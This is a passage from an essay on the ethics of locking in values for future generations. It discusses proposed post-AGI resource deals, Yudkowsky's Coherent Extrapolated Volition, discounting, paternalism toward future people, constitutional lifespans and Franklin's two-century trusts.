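| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
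| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

With a 90 per cent chance of winning, the stronger side would still accept an even split, but with a 95 per cent chance it would demand more. Suppose the odds are even today, and both sides expect that within a year one of them will have a 90 per cent chance of winning. If they wait, the surplus will fall by 3,784 units, whichever side pulls ahead. Moorhouse proves more generally that waiting always reduces the surplus on average, because today's odds should already equal the average of the odds both sides expect tomorrow, and a move away from even odds destroys more surplus than an equal move towards them creates.

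The example depends on two assumptions that real governments might not meet. The first is that each government values additional resources less as it gains more. A government that wanted to spread its ideology over as many planets as possible might value every unit equally. It would then value the gamble at just over 5,000 units and see no benefit in an even split. The second assumption is that both governments agree on the odds. If each were 95 per cent sure of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no deal would be possible.

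Moorhouse also considers deals between individuals, including some about moral questions. For example, Ava might care much more about having resources if there turn out to be objective facts about how to do good. She and Ben could agree that he will pay her if a trusted AI system later concludes that such facts exist, and that she will pay him if it concludes that they don't.

His main worry about all these deals is that people would make them before they were wise enough. Some would later realise that their bet had been foolish from the start, rather than just unlucky. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

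To prevent this, Moorhouse suggests testing whether people understand a deal before letting them enter it, and voiding deals that were clearly misjudged given what the parties could have known at the time. Society could also cap how much anyone may stake, perhaps at 10 per cent of their eventual claim on future resources, and restrict what winners do with their gains, for instance by forbidding them to build weapons.

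Great powers could also negotiate in stages. Their first deal might cover only the resources they expect to use within about 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 similarly provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But if one side is much stronger by the time they renegotiate, it can demand better terms, and both sides might race to be the stronger one. A short deal therefore leaves future people more room to choose but gives up much of the benefit of agreeing early.

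Moorhouse's basic case for early deals is that the parties improve their own prospects and "nobody else is hurt". This is doubtful once we count people who don't exist yet. Suppose two island families each have an even chance of becoming strong enough to seize the only spring, and they agree to own half of it each for ever. Fifty years later, a girl born into a third family has to buy her water from one of them. The deal is probably better for her than a seizure, because she has two sellers instead of one, but it is worse for her than a spring that belonged to everyone. Nearly any division looks harmless in Moorhouse's example because it assumes that one country will take almost everything if there is no deal.

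The non-identity problem offers an easier defence, since this particular girl probably owes her existence to the deal, but the same reasoning implies that almost no long-term deal could hurt the unborn, even one between the two families to enslave them. The claim is also harder to defend for people alive today, since dividing all future resources between the United States and China would leave nothing for Brazil. Moorhouse does say that the same reasoning could apply to deals among other states and groups, and including more of them would help.

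The consent version of the argument holds that early deals are better than most plans because the parties actually agree to them. But they agree only for themselves. Moorhouse compares their shared uncertainty to Rawls's veil of ignorance but admits that the veil is only partial. The negotiators don't know whether Washington or Beijing will come out ahead, but they do know that they won't be born in 2300 without a share. People not yet born are bound by other people's consent, which is arguably worse than being bound by a plan that nobody claims is based on consent.

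The power version has mixed implications. As Moorhouse stresses, two owners are less dangerous than one, because a single autocrat could impose his values on everybody and leave them no way out. But the deal needs an enforcer. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, doubted that the stronger party would keep its word, since powerful parties have often broken such promises. Moorhouse hopes that AI systems could enforce the terms, even against the country that built them. The better such systems worked, the harder it would be for later Americans and Chinese to change the deal, even if they all wanted to. Most of his guardrails protect the parties from their own mistakes, and only renegotiation in stages gives a say to anyone born later. One could add a rule that the deal lapses if the living citizens of both countries vote to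 end it. The original parties would give up very little, because neither could escape the deal without the other's agreement.

### Acting on what people would want

A comment on the EA Forum's copy of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposes that the most valuable early deal would be for the United States and China to build a joint superintelligence aligned to "the good". The two countries would then have to agree on how it should find out what is good. The best-known proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), in which the machine would act on what people would want if they knew more, rather than having anyone's present values written into it.

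Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, imagines a man called Fred who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. He wants box A in one sense, but he also wants box B in the sense that he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this second kind of want Fred's volition. In his proposal, a very capable AI would model everybody's mind and work out what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together. It would then act on the wishes that most people turned out to share.

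The AI would also estimate how far to trust each result. Yudkowsky calls a volition spread out if it is hard to predict, muddled if it contradicts itself, and distant if the actual person would find it hard to understand. All three would make the AI more cautious, especially about bringing something about, and it could prevent something with less agreement. Where it couldn't predict what people would decide, it would leave the decision to them. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example that the AI should stop people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that prevented, but should stay out of the choice of pizza toppings, because people might never agree about them.

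Yudkowsky intends all this as a starting procedure. If people's extrapolated wishes favoured a different procedure, or none, the AI would replace itself or shut down. He thinks this protects later people from the programmers' mistakes. Arbital gives the example of the ancient Greeks building the first superintelligence. If they had programmed in their own values, the page suggests, they would have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. They would have done better to tell it to find out what they would want if they understood more, and we may be in much the same position.

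The proposal is also meant to give rivals less to fight about. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are honest enough to worry about their own errors and who ask what advice they would give an atheist building the same machine. They can't expect him to obey the Qur'an, so the best they can do is tell him to consult wiser versions of himself and everyone else. He could give them the same advice. If the two groups of settlers both planned to follow it, neither would lose much by finishing second, so they would have much less reason to race.

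Yudkowsky refuses to add a bill of rights, even though his procedure might let a majority mistreat a minority. He expects that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. At that rate a single right has a 70 per cent chance of being correct, but if the mistakes are independent, all ten would be correct only about 3 per cent of the time. This supports keeping the list of permanent protections very short. Yudkowsky doesn't object to permanent rights as such, but he wants someone wiser than himself to write them. He guesses that the procedure's successor will contain a bill of rights, which might bind every later system even if people change their minds.

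Nate Soares, another writer on AI safety, makes a related argument in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*. He thinks a small group may have to take some drastic step to stop AI from destroying humanity, because no competent worldwide collaboration exists to do it. But he considers it morally imperative that the group not directly decide how the future goes, which he compares to the Romans locking in their morals 2,000 years ago. He thinks the group should end the immediate danger, avoid making lasting decisions under time pressure, then hand the future to a process that leaves room for moral growth. He says that if they do this properly, it shouldn't matter who they are.

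Soares leaves Yudkowsky's proposal out of his post because many people hear it as another political opinion about how the future should go. They have a point, since someone has to choose which process will decide the future. As Yudkowsky admits, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Whoever makes that choice would also need enough power to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, and everyone would depend on their restraint until they handed that power over. Soares is reassured because the serious researchers he knows take moral humility for granted. A republican would object that people are not free if they have to rely on their rulers' humility.

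It is hard to fix some values without wanting to fix more. One commenter on Soares's post agreed that we should fight against bad futures rather than for particular good ones, but saw that preserving people's freedom also preserves the possibility of torture. The commenter most dreaded being offered a button that would end all suffering but lock in the commenter's own opinions about the good life.

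### Whose wishes the machine would consult

Yudkowsky's procedure starts from the people alive when someone switches it on. He writes that it takes account of the billions "now in existence", and Arbital likewise specifies currently existing humans. The Arbital page gives several reasons for leaving out the dead, other animals and minds elsewhere in the universe. The living are a simple group to agree on, and the excluded groups cannot protest or withdraw support. If including those groups would be right, the living would presumably want to include them once they knew more, so the AI would do so anyway.

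These reasons would exclude future people too, but two of them seem weak in their case. The consent version of the objection is precisely that the unborn cannot protest, so this can hardly be a reason to leave them out. The page also proposes including infants and uncontacted tribes, who know nothing about AI and have no influence over it, partly because they will be present in the future. This is even more true of people who will be born there. A commenter on the page makes a similar point by imagining Evelyn, a parent of many children, who argues that future generations should get a share of the votes. The commenter also doubts that "everyone now alive" is an obvious place to stop.

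The last reason, that wiser versions of us would look after anyone we had left out, is more persuasive. We know that many living people care about their descendants. But Arbital describes a case in which this would fail. Suppose 90 per cent of people are selfish even after extrapolation, and they choose a world in which they have rights themselves but may create artificial people and hurt them. The victims would not yet exist when the machine extrapolated people's wishes, so theirs would not be included. Arbital suggests a veto based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. That might well save the victims, but it would give a smaller group of living people power over everyone else.

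Yudkowsky sees a danger in letting people today veto the future a machine is about to create. He imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the year 2000. Many would be horrified that slavery had ended, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. With a veto, they would probably have blocked some of the best things about that future. But if nobody looks at what the machine is about to do, nobody can catch a disastrous mistake. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the result and answer only yes or no, though this would still leave a person of the present deciding whether later people may have their world.

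Coherent extrapolated volition answers the knowledge version well, because the machine must start by addressing our ignorance. For the consent version, it offers only hypothetical consent, and only from people alive now. Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, no human helper should overrule him in the name of his true wishes. He allows the AI to go further because it could predict Fred much better than a friend could, but knowing Fred better doesn't give the AI the consent he refused.

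Whether the proposal answers the power version depends on what happens after the machine is running. Yudkowsky says that future generations should be able to rethink today's decisions, and he expects people to vote directly once they are wise enough. If they could vote the machine out, they would be much freer than the islanders of plan A. If the machine decided when they were wise enough, or if its successor's bill of rights lasted for ever, they would live under rules chosen by an idealised version of their ancestors.

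Including the unborn would not be simple either. The machine could model Fred because he already had a mind to start from. To model the fifth generation of islanders, it would first have to predict who they would be and how they would grow up, and much of that would depend on what the machine did next.

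## Whether a plan can ignore preferences that do not exist yet

A machine that tried to give the fifth generation of islanders what they wanted would have helped to shape those wants, and human planners have the same problem. Preferences are endogenous when they are used to judge a plan that shaped them. For instance, an islander's love of the compulsory faith is endogenous if she learned it in the schools that plan A set up. While the founders are still deciding whether to build those schools, it is hard to say what it would mean for them to respect her preferences.

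### Three plans and the people they produce

Suppose the founders know exactly how their descendants will rate each plan on a scale from 0 to 10. People who grow up under plan A will rate it 9, because they love the faith and take pride in their families' work. They will rate plan B 3, because a life without a settled faith sounds lonely to them. People who grow up under plan B will rate B 9 and A 3.

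Either plan will satisfy the descendants' preferences, and whichever plan the founders choose, their descendants will agree that the other would have been far worse. The goal of satisfying those preferences therefore gives the founders no way to choose between the plans. They already have a perfect forecast and still can't use it to decide, whereas the knowledge version of the objection treats future preferences as facts that planners have failed to discover.

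Suppose they also consider a more selfish version of plan C. They still write no charter, but they use up most of the seed, timber and tools themselves and raise their children to want little. The children are perfectly happy with a hut and a bowl of porridge, so the children rate this plan at 10.

| Who gives the rating | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C, with the stores used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who grow up under A | 9 | 3 | 1 |
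| People who grow up under B | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| People who grow up under C | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If the founders should choose the plan that will most satisfy the people who live under it, they should choose plan C. This rule lets them use up resources their children will need, as long as they teach their children not to mind.

The founders could instead average each plan's ratings across all three groups. Plans A and B would each score 5.7, and plan C would score 4.3. But at most one of these groups will ever exist, and the averages depend on which plans the founders happen to think of. If they imagined a fourth plan whose people would rate A at 0 and B at 9, A's average would fall to about 4.3 and B's would rise to 6.5. Plan B would then rank first because of the opinions of people nobody intends to bring into existence.

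The ratings also show why later endorsement, meaning approval by the people who grew up under a plan, is weak evidence that the plan was good. All three plans would get it, including the one in which the founders ate the seed. Disapproval is more informative. If the islanders still rated plan A at 3 after a lifetime in its schools, the plan would have failed even though those schools had shaped their preferences. Approval is also stronger evidence when people have had a fair chance to disapprove, as islanders who kept the faith after arguing with unbelievers have and islanders who never met an unbeliever have not.

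Zwarthoed (2015), in *Cheap Preferences and Intergenerational Justice*, examines whether one generation may raise the next to want little. She considers the view that only well-being by people's own standards matters, and that each generation should leave the next at least as good a prospect of such well-being as it inherited. On this view, parents may, and perhaps must, give their children tastes that take few resources to satisfy. Two of the objections she discusses are that this interferes with the children's autonomy and that it is unfair, since the parents can keep their own tastes, which take more to satisfy, and use up the resources.

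Zwarthoed answers the first objection by treating autonomy as something children should end up with, not something they need before anyone shapes their tastes. The founders may teach their children to like porridge if they also teach them to examine and change what they like. This also helps with fairness, because some of the children may decide that they want more than porridge, and the founders have to leave enough in the store for them to act on that decision.

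This is a good answer to plan C, but the founders might avoid the objection by not teaching the children to question anything. Zwarthoed replies that in most circumstances people's well-being is more secure if they have the skills that autonomy requires. That seems plausible, since people who can enjoy only porridge will suffer if the oat crop fails. But the reply covers only most circumstances, and people might sometimes be safer if they are ignorant and content.

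Her measure of well-being also gives the founders a reason to leave people more than one way to live. She adds up how satisfied people would be in every life open to them, not just in the one they choose. A single life rated at 10 scores 10, while three lives rated at 9, 8 and 6 score 23. The measure is rough, though, because the founders could raise the score by counting trivial variations, such as eating porridge with or without salt, as separate lives.

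### Plastic trees

Writers on the environment were discussing this problem in the 1970s. Martin Krieger wrote in 1973 that there was probably very little wrong with plastic trees, because society conditions how people experience nature and substitutes could give most people the feeling of it. Zwarthoed writes in *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?* that some readers thought Krieger was just working out what follows if only satisfied preferences matter. Others, including the philosopher Mark Sagoff, thought Krieger's conclusion showed that this view was absurd. Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, quotes a later statement by Sagoff that our decisions about the environment will largely determine what future people are like and what they want.

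The political philosopher Brian Barry imagined people walking on artificial grass among plastic trees while electronic birds sang overhead. If they did not miss the real things, he wrote, "something horrible would have happened to human beings". Zwarthoed extends the story so that these people have everything they want. Machines stabilise the soil, absorb carbon and make protein, and everybody is at least as well off as the Western middle class is today. Solow's duty to leave people a general capacity for well-being would not obviously rule out this world.

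It is unclear how far people would adapt. The biophilia hypothesis holds that humans are instinctively attracted to living things, which would limit how happy they could be without them. But Zwarthoed reports that the evidence so far better supports the opposite hypothesis (that nature provokes fear), and that culture and education affect how much people want contact with nature.

People can also adapt without anyone planning it. *The Human Relation With Nature and Technological Nature* describes "environmental generational amnesia", in which each generation adapts to a gradual loss of nature and lowers its idea of a full human life. If the island lost a tenth of its remaining bird species in every generation, about 65 per cent would be gone after ten generations, but each generation would have seen only a tenth disappear. Islanders in the tenth generation might sincerely say that they had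 plenty of birds. *Adaptation and the Future of Human Life* accepts that people will adapt to technological substitutes for nature, but points out that their lives can still be poorer.

Barry considered judging what we leave future people by our own idea of a good life rather than by their preferences. He objected that we don't agree on what a good life is, and that even if we did, it would be presumptuous and unfair to decide for them. So he suggested leaving them the opportunity to live well by their own standards.

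Zwarthoed points out that adaptation is a problem for this suggestion too. Simply counting options doesn't work. If people lost a songbird and gained a vaccine against colds, they would have as many options as before, and choosing whether to brush your teeth before or after a shower would count as much as choosing a religion. If we instead value a set of options by the one people would pick, the others add nothing. We might keep the others because we don't know which one people will pick, but people who have only one option may learn to like it, so this reason isn't enough either.

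Zwarthoed therefore turns to the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that autonomous people need options varied enough to let them use the physical, emotional, imaginative and intellectual capacities that humans have an innate drive to exercise. She thinks living plants and animals help people develop these capacities in a way other surroundings don't. Raz's account also explains what is wrong with plan A's fixed trades. A family of weavers may never use most of their abilities, even if they are happy weaving.

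The weavers could reject this idea of a good life, and then the founders would be relying on their own values again. But if some human drives are innate, neither plan's schools create them, so the founders can use those drives to compare the plans without first deciding which kind of people to raise.

### What planners can know about remote people

Martin Golding raised a different doubt in *Obligations to Future Generations* (1972). He thought we have obligations to future people only to the extent that they belong to our moral community, and that this depends on whether we know what to want for them. We don't know how people in the far future will live or what they will consider a good life. Golding argued that the further away they are, the less likely we are to have an obligation to promote their good.

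*Environmental Ethics* calls a broader form of this argument the "ignorance excuse" and gives some evidence for it, such as the fact that 19th-century forecasts of the 20th century now seem quaint. But it also holds that our responsibility grows with our knowledge and power.

Golding's view has a strange consequence for lock-in. Founders who make plan A permanent can be fairly sure that their descendants will share their idea of a good life, so they would owe those descendants more than founders who left theirs free to change. They could therefore acquire obligations to people by imposing values on them. *Justice and Future Generations* similarly objects that Golding's account leads to "an odd and undesirable form of relativism".

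Barry answered this kind of doubt in a 1977 essay by arguing that our remote descendants are unlikely to want skin cancer, soil erosion or flooded coasts, whatever else they want. Some needs are common to almost any way of life. Kavka makes much the same point about ignorance with his list of basic needs, but common needs also help with endogenous preferences. If the founders asked the three groups in the table to rate clean water, all of them would give it a 10, because no school can teach people to live without it. The founders can therefore protect the spring before deciding anything about the schools. But they can't choose between plans A and B this way, since both could include clean water.

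Neighbouring generations can learn more about each other than distant ones can. In her work on cheap preferences, Zwarthoed borrows the economist John Harsanyi's idea that people can imagine what it is like for somebody else to get what she wants. Parents and children who are alive together could use this idea to agree on a standard for comparing their well-being. The children could later do the same with their own children. This seems realistic for two or three generations. Over twenty, small changes in the standard could add up until the first generation would no longer recognise it.

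### Whether a democracy answers only to the living

If future people have no preferences yet, one might conclude that a government should consider only those of the living. Some economists came close to this view in a debate about discounting, which means giving benefits and harms less weight the further in the future they are. In 1990, when Robinson was writing, American federal agencies had to use a rate of 10 per cent a year. At that rate, an oil spill that will cost a million dollars a century from now counts as a loss of about 73 dollars today.

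Part of the case for discounting is that money spent on one project could have earned a return elsewhere. Robinson explains that economists increasingly accounted for this separately and based the discount rate on how much living people prefer benefits now to benefits later. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that this preference was irrational, and that the government, as trustee for unborn generations, should protect them from it. In 1963 Stephen Marglin called Pigou's scepticism "authoritarian". He thought democratic principles required the government to rely only on individuals' preferences about time, which in practice means the preferences of people alive now.

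Marglin thought that people may save little of their own money but still want public projects that help future generations. He therefore expected them to prefer a lower discount rate for those projects, and didn't think the government should simply copy the market. But on his view, the government should provide for future generations only as much as living people want it to.

An obvious reply is that this disenfranchises everyone who hasn't been born. Robinson quotes a version of it from Rawls, who points out that someone can support democracy without thinking majorities are always right. Rawls thinks a public decision about saving is especially open to question because the people it injures are absent. If all three hundred founders vote to burn the forest, we learn what they want but not whether burning it is fair. They also can't defend the vote by saying that people should be free to make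 their own mistakes, because other people will live with the consequences.

Discounting is also unfair to some people who are already alive. *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that generations overlap. With a discount rate of 3 per cent and 25 years between generations, a government would value the lifetime welfare of people aged 50 or more about twice as highly as their children's and four times as highly as their grandchildren's. So even a government that counted only the living would have a reason not to discount in this way. But the argument doesn't apply to people in 2300, because nobody alive today will still be alive then.

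The economist Chichilnisky (2010), in *Sustainable development*, offers a more general test, in which neither the present nor the future may be a dictator. Roughly, the present is a dictator if, for any two plans, there is a date after which nothing that happens could change which one ranks higher. The future is a dictator if what happens to any finite number of generations never affects the ranking. Ordinary discounting makes the present a dictator, because distant effects eventually become too small to matter. Chichilnisky proves that some ways of ranking plans avoid both.

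These are good reasons to reject Marglin's conclusion, but they don't settle how to give future people a vote. If the founders set aside ballots for the fifth generation, they would have to decide whether to count the votes of people who grow up under plan A or under plan B, and each group would vote for its own plan. Marglin is right that only the living have preferences now, but future people will have interests, and poisoned water will make them ill whatever they prefer.

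### Paternalism towards people who do not exist

*Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling* warns of "cosmic-scale paternalism" and also stresses how little we know about what future people will want. It may be hard to make both complaints about the same act. In *On the Possibility (and Acceptability) of Paternalism towards Future People*, Bengtson (2019) argues that we can act paternalistically towards a future person only if our act does not prevent her from coming into existence, she can make the choice herself without significant disadvantage, and there is no significant uncertainty about her preferences when we act.

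The condition about uncertainty makes sense, because paternalism usually means overriding somebody's wishes for her own good. Founders who have no idea what their descendants will want may be reckless, but they are not overriding any preference they know of. The condition about making the choice herself excludes decisions that can't wait. If the founders left their grandchildren to decide where to put the harbour, everyone would go without one for decades. The condition doesn't exclude choosing the grandchildren's husbands and wives, because the grandchildren could easily do that themselves.

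Bengtson's example is constitutional policies that people adopt because they don't trust future people to choose wisely. Suppose a constitution's founders are confident that their great-grandchildren will like spirits, so they permanently ban distilling. This looks clearly paternalistic. A ban on slavery is mostly not paternalistic, because it protects people from one another. It would be paternalistic only towards someone who wanted to sell herself into slavery.

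Plan A is harder to call paternalistic. If its schools work, the founders know what their descendants will want, and the charter won't go against anybody's wishes. Yet founders who shape everything their great-grandchildren believe, which is the power Lewis feared, interfere with them more than founders who forbid them to drink. Someone who objects to lock-in only because it is paternalistic will therefore overlook some of the most thorough kinds.

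Whether paternalism is acceptable depends partly on whether it works. *Paternalism at a Distance* separates objections about a state's effectiveness and its effects on autonomy from the objection that the state has no standing to judge what is good for people. Even if the ban on spirits prevented a great deal of misery, the great-grandchildren could still object that the founders had no standing to judge what was good for them.

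An essay from the Prindle Institute suggests that paternalism is objectionable when it stops someone from doing what she wants and is entitled to do. The great-grandchildren will be adults, so a permanent ban on distilling seems objectionable by this standard. An ordinary law would be easier to defend, since the great-grandchildren could repeal it.

Bengtson also sees value in approaching these questions through theories of justice as well as paternalism. This seems right, because founders can wrong their descendants without being paternalistic. Founders who use up the seed, for example, are not doing it for their descendants' good.

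### Agreement that nobody could have given

The islanders never agreed to plan A's charter. But they would also have inherited the ban on slavery under plan B, and the harbour and the language even under the original plan C, without agreeing to them. Nobody consents to the world they inherit, so a lack of consent is not enough on its own to make lock-in wrong.

A comparison with medicine better explains why consent matters here. A surgeon may stop an unconscious patient's bleeding without asking her, but he may not straighten her nose, because she can decide about that when she wakes up. Similarly, the founders may dig a well but should leave decisions about marriage to the people who will marry. To justify making a decision permanent, they would have to show that leaving it open is dangerous, as delaying treatment for the bleeding would be. The argument for a permanent ban on civilisation-ending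 weapons is based on a claim of this kind, but the claim would be much harder to support for a permanent religion.

When planners can't get actual consent, they might rely on hypothetical consent, later endorsement or a real power to revise. The non-identity problem affects all three, because the people who would rate plan A at 9 would never be born under plan B. The philosopher Ernest Partridge similarly argued that the attacks of 11 September 2001 replaced one set of possible future people with another, because they changed the behaviour of perhaps 90 per cent of the world's population at least slightly.

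Planners can still compare the two populations. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper on longtermism and the non-identity problem describes an argument by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill about raising the average well-being of a large future population of roughly fixed size. An average can rise even if no particular person is better off than she would otherwise have been. Consent differs from average well-being because particular people have to give it.

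Hypothetical consent depends heavily on what we imagine people know and want. Suppose an islander doesn't know who she will be, but knows she will grow up under whichever plan she chooses and cares only about being satisfied. By the ratings in the table, she would choose plan C and let the founders eat the seed. To avoid this, we can follow Rawls and suppose that she wants things that are useful whatever her aims turn out to be. She would then want the founders to leave the seed.

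The non-identity problem creates a further difficulty, because a particular islander may agree to any plan that leads to her birth and gives her a life worth living. We therefore have to imagine a representative of whoever turns out to live on the island. She can help us find fair rules, but her agreement is not that of any actual islander. Coherent extrapolated volition avoids this problem only by starting with people who already exist.

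Later endorsement comes from actual people, but the non-identity problem makes it even less reliable. An islander may approve of plan A just because she is glad to be alive. A man whose parents met in a refugee camp can be glad that they met without approving of the war that sent them there. In addition, the people most likely to condemn plan A are those who would have grown up under plan B, and they will never exist if the founders choose plan A.

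A real power to revise is the best of the three substitutes for consent. It requires that later people be able to change what they inherit, whether or not they like it at first. This lets them dissent effectively, as Madison's argument from tacit consent requires, even though nobody asked for their consent beforehand.

The non-identity problem barely affects this objection. An islander who cannot leave her family's trade can object that she is unable to leave now, however she came to exist, without claiming that another plan would have made her better off. Similarly, a woman whose parents met only because somebody enslaved them still has every right to be free.

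This power has to include more than a vote. The contented islanders of plan A could vote to abolish the charter, but they have never seriously considered living without it. They would also need to learn about other ways of life and have enough land and stores to try one. The founders could teach every child the best arguments against the faith and give anyone who left it a fair share of the fields. If most islanders still kept the faith, that would be much better evidence that it suited them.

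Plan B gives later islanders much more power to revise than plan A does, and it would give them still more if they could replace the two-thirds rule. But some decisions are irreversible under any rules. If the founders drive a songbird to extinction, no later vote can bring it back, and people who never heard it may not miss it. The founders would have to decide without their descendants' consent whether to protect the bird.

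## Whether the living can bind distant generations at all

Critics and defenders of lock-in both assume that the living can bind distant generations, but there is little historical evidence for this. Later people can't bring back an extinct songbird, but they can stop obeying a charter. If every charter fails within a few generations, the power version of the objection largely fails, because a charter's writers have no power over people who are free to ignore it. The case for fixing values in advance fails too, since a permanent ban on slavery protects nobody once the islanders stop enforcing it.

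### How long constitutions last

National constitutions are the closest thing to the island's charter that people have adopted often enough to study statistically. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identifies 792 new constitutions in independent states between 1789 and 2006, excluding the United Kingdom. By 2006, countries had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended another 82, while 192 were still in force. Because nobody knew how long those 192 would last, the paper uses a survival model, the method medical researchers use to estimate lifespans when some patients are still alive.

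The average constitution lasts 17 years. About 7 per cent end within two years, half end within 18, and only 19 per cent reach 50. A later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half last more than 19 years, which is also Jefferson's limit. Western European constitutions last 32 years on average and African ones about 10. The overall average has fallen from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 since. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!* adds four new constitutions from 2022 to 2025, in Tunisia, Gabon, Togo and Guinea.

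These figures partly understate how long founders keep their influence. Elkins and colleagues count a constitution as replaced when a country changes it without following its amendment procedure, even if the country keeps much of the content. Across 92 features, new constitutions had a correlation of 0.53 with the ones they replaced, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The figures can also overstate founders' influence, because a constitution can survive in name while people amend most of its content. For example, Augusto Pinochet's 1980 constitution outlasted his dictatorship in Chile, but only with major amendments.

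The constitutions that last longest tend to be the ones that bind people least. Elkins and colleagues used each constitution's amendment rules, such as the majority required, to estimate how easy it was to amend. One that was much easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was much harder. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that Ginsburg and Melton credit the 200-year life of Norway's constitution mainly to how easy it is to change. They find that only 14 of 900 national constitutions have lasted 100 years, although many of the 900 are too young to have had the chance.

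This is only a correlation, but it suggests a problem for the founders of plan B. Later islanders may throw out the whole charter if its rules are rigid. With flexible rules, the charter may last for centuries, but only because each generation can rewrite it.

The end of a constitution does not necessarily set later people free. Elkins and colleagues trace most replacements to leaders who wanted more power than the constitution allowed. Brazil's constitution of 1934 would have prevented President Getúlio Vargas from standing for re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and replaced it with one that suited him better. The founders had failed to bind Vargas, but most Brazilians had no more say than before. This should also worry anyone who wants to fix protections in advance, because it suggests that those protections are most likely to fail when somebody powerful wants to violate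 them.

### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some constitutions contain a few rules that no majority can lawfully change. Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 Basic Law forbids amendments that would affect the division of the country into states, the states' basic role in making laws, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state. The Federal Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that violates these limits, even if parliament passed it unanimously.

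An unamendable clause blocks amendment but can't physically stop people from replacing the constitution. Under Article 146, Germany's Basic Law will lapse when the German people freely adopt a new constitution, though lawyers disagree about whether the new one would have to respect the same principles. In 1884, France's parliament barred proposals to abolish the republican form of government. But in July 1940, after Germany had defeated France, parliament gave Marshal Pétain the power to write a new constitution, and the republic ended.

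Such clauses may still make a difference. Elkins and colleagues point out that no outside authority enforces a constitution against a government, so citizens have to do it together. Each of them would rather not resist alone. When a rule is clear and written down, everyone knows what counts as a violation, so each person can be more confident that others will resist too. If a would-be slaveholder on the island breaks the ban in plan B, people who might have argued about whether he had gone too far can see at once that he has. But the ban works this way only if enough of the living still care about it. Beckman's reply, that the living give old laws their force, therefore fits these clauses fairly well.

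An old rule can constrain later generations when it lets a minority block everyone else from changing it. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, reports in its review of 2025 that Fiji's requirements for amending its constitution were so demanding that reform was nearly impossible. The Gambia has repeatedly failed to reach the majority it needs for reforms that many people there think necessary. Many people in both countries were therefore living under their predecessors' rules when they wanted different ones. In Fiji, this constraint lasted until 2025, when judges reinterpreted the requirements.

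### Franklin's two hundred years

In June 1789, three months before Jefferson wrote to Madison, Benjamin Franklin added two trusts to his will, each to run for 200 years. According to *Ben Franklin's Gift That Keeps On Giving*, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for the cities to lend at 5 per cent to young married artisans who had finished their apprenticeships.

Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?* gives Franklin's calculations, which relied on compound interest. After 100 years each fund would hold £131,000, and the city would spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century. Each fund would then hold £4,061,000, of which £1,061,000 would go to the city and £3 million to the state.

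The cities followed Franklin's timetable more closely than the funds met his growth targets. By 1890, Boston's fund had reached 57 per cent of its target and Philadelphia's only 18 per cent (BenefitsPRO, 2017). TIME's *Ben's Bad Calculation* attributes the shortfall to borrowers who defaulted in the mid-19th century. The apprenticeship system Franklin had known was also disappearing, so fewer people qualified for the loans.

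Woltman (1990), in *Benjamin Franklin’s ‘Penny Saved’ Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities*, reported about $4.5 million in Boston and $520,000 in Philadelphia when Franklin's trusts ended. My Modern Met gives about $2 million for Philadelphia. Both figures may be right, because $520,000 is 26 per cent of $2 million, roughly the share of the final sum that Franklin's formula gave the city. Either way, the funds fell far short of his forecast, which TIME converts to $18 million.

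People also changed what the money was for. Part of Philadelphia's fund went to the Franklin Institute, a science museum. The institute's *Benjamin Franklin’s Donor Story* says it received another $850,000 after the 200 years ended, which supported a building campaign that included an IMAX cinema. In Boston, according to Grunge's *Here's Who Inherited Benjamin Franklin's Money After He Died*, the Massachusetts legislature passed a law in 1958 to end the trust early, but a court intervened. From 1960, more than 7,000 medical students received loans from the Franklin trusts. Franklin thus kept some money invested for two centuries, but he had much less control over who benefited.

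Courts can adapt an outdated charitable trust, provided the new purpose resembles the donor's. Lawyers call this power cy-près, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". When the abolitionist Francis Jackson died in 1861, he left money to turn public opinion against slavery. The United States abolished slavery before the courts had settled his will, and in 1867 a Massachusetts court applied the money to educating freed slaves.

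Judges doing this still try to follow the donor's wishes, so the living don't simply take the money. But the judges have to decide what the donor would have wanted in a world he never saw. If the island's founders left an orchard to support priests and there were no priests left, a later judge might give the fruit to schoolteachers. Over several centuries, the orchard's use could move far from what the founders intended, even if each judge stayed close to the previous decision.

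### What artificial general intelligence could change

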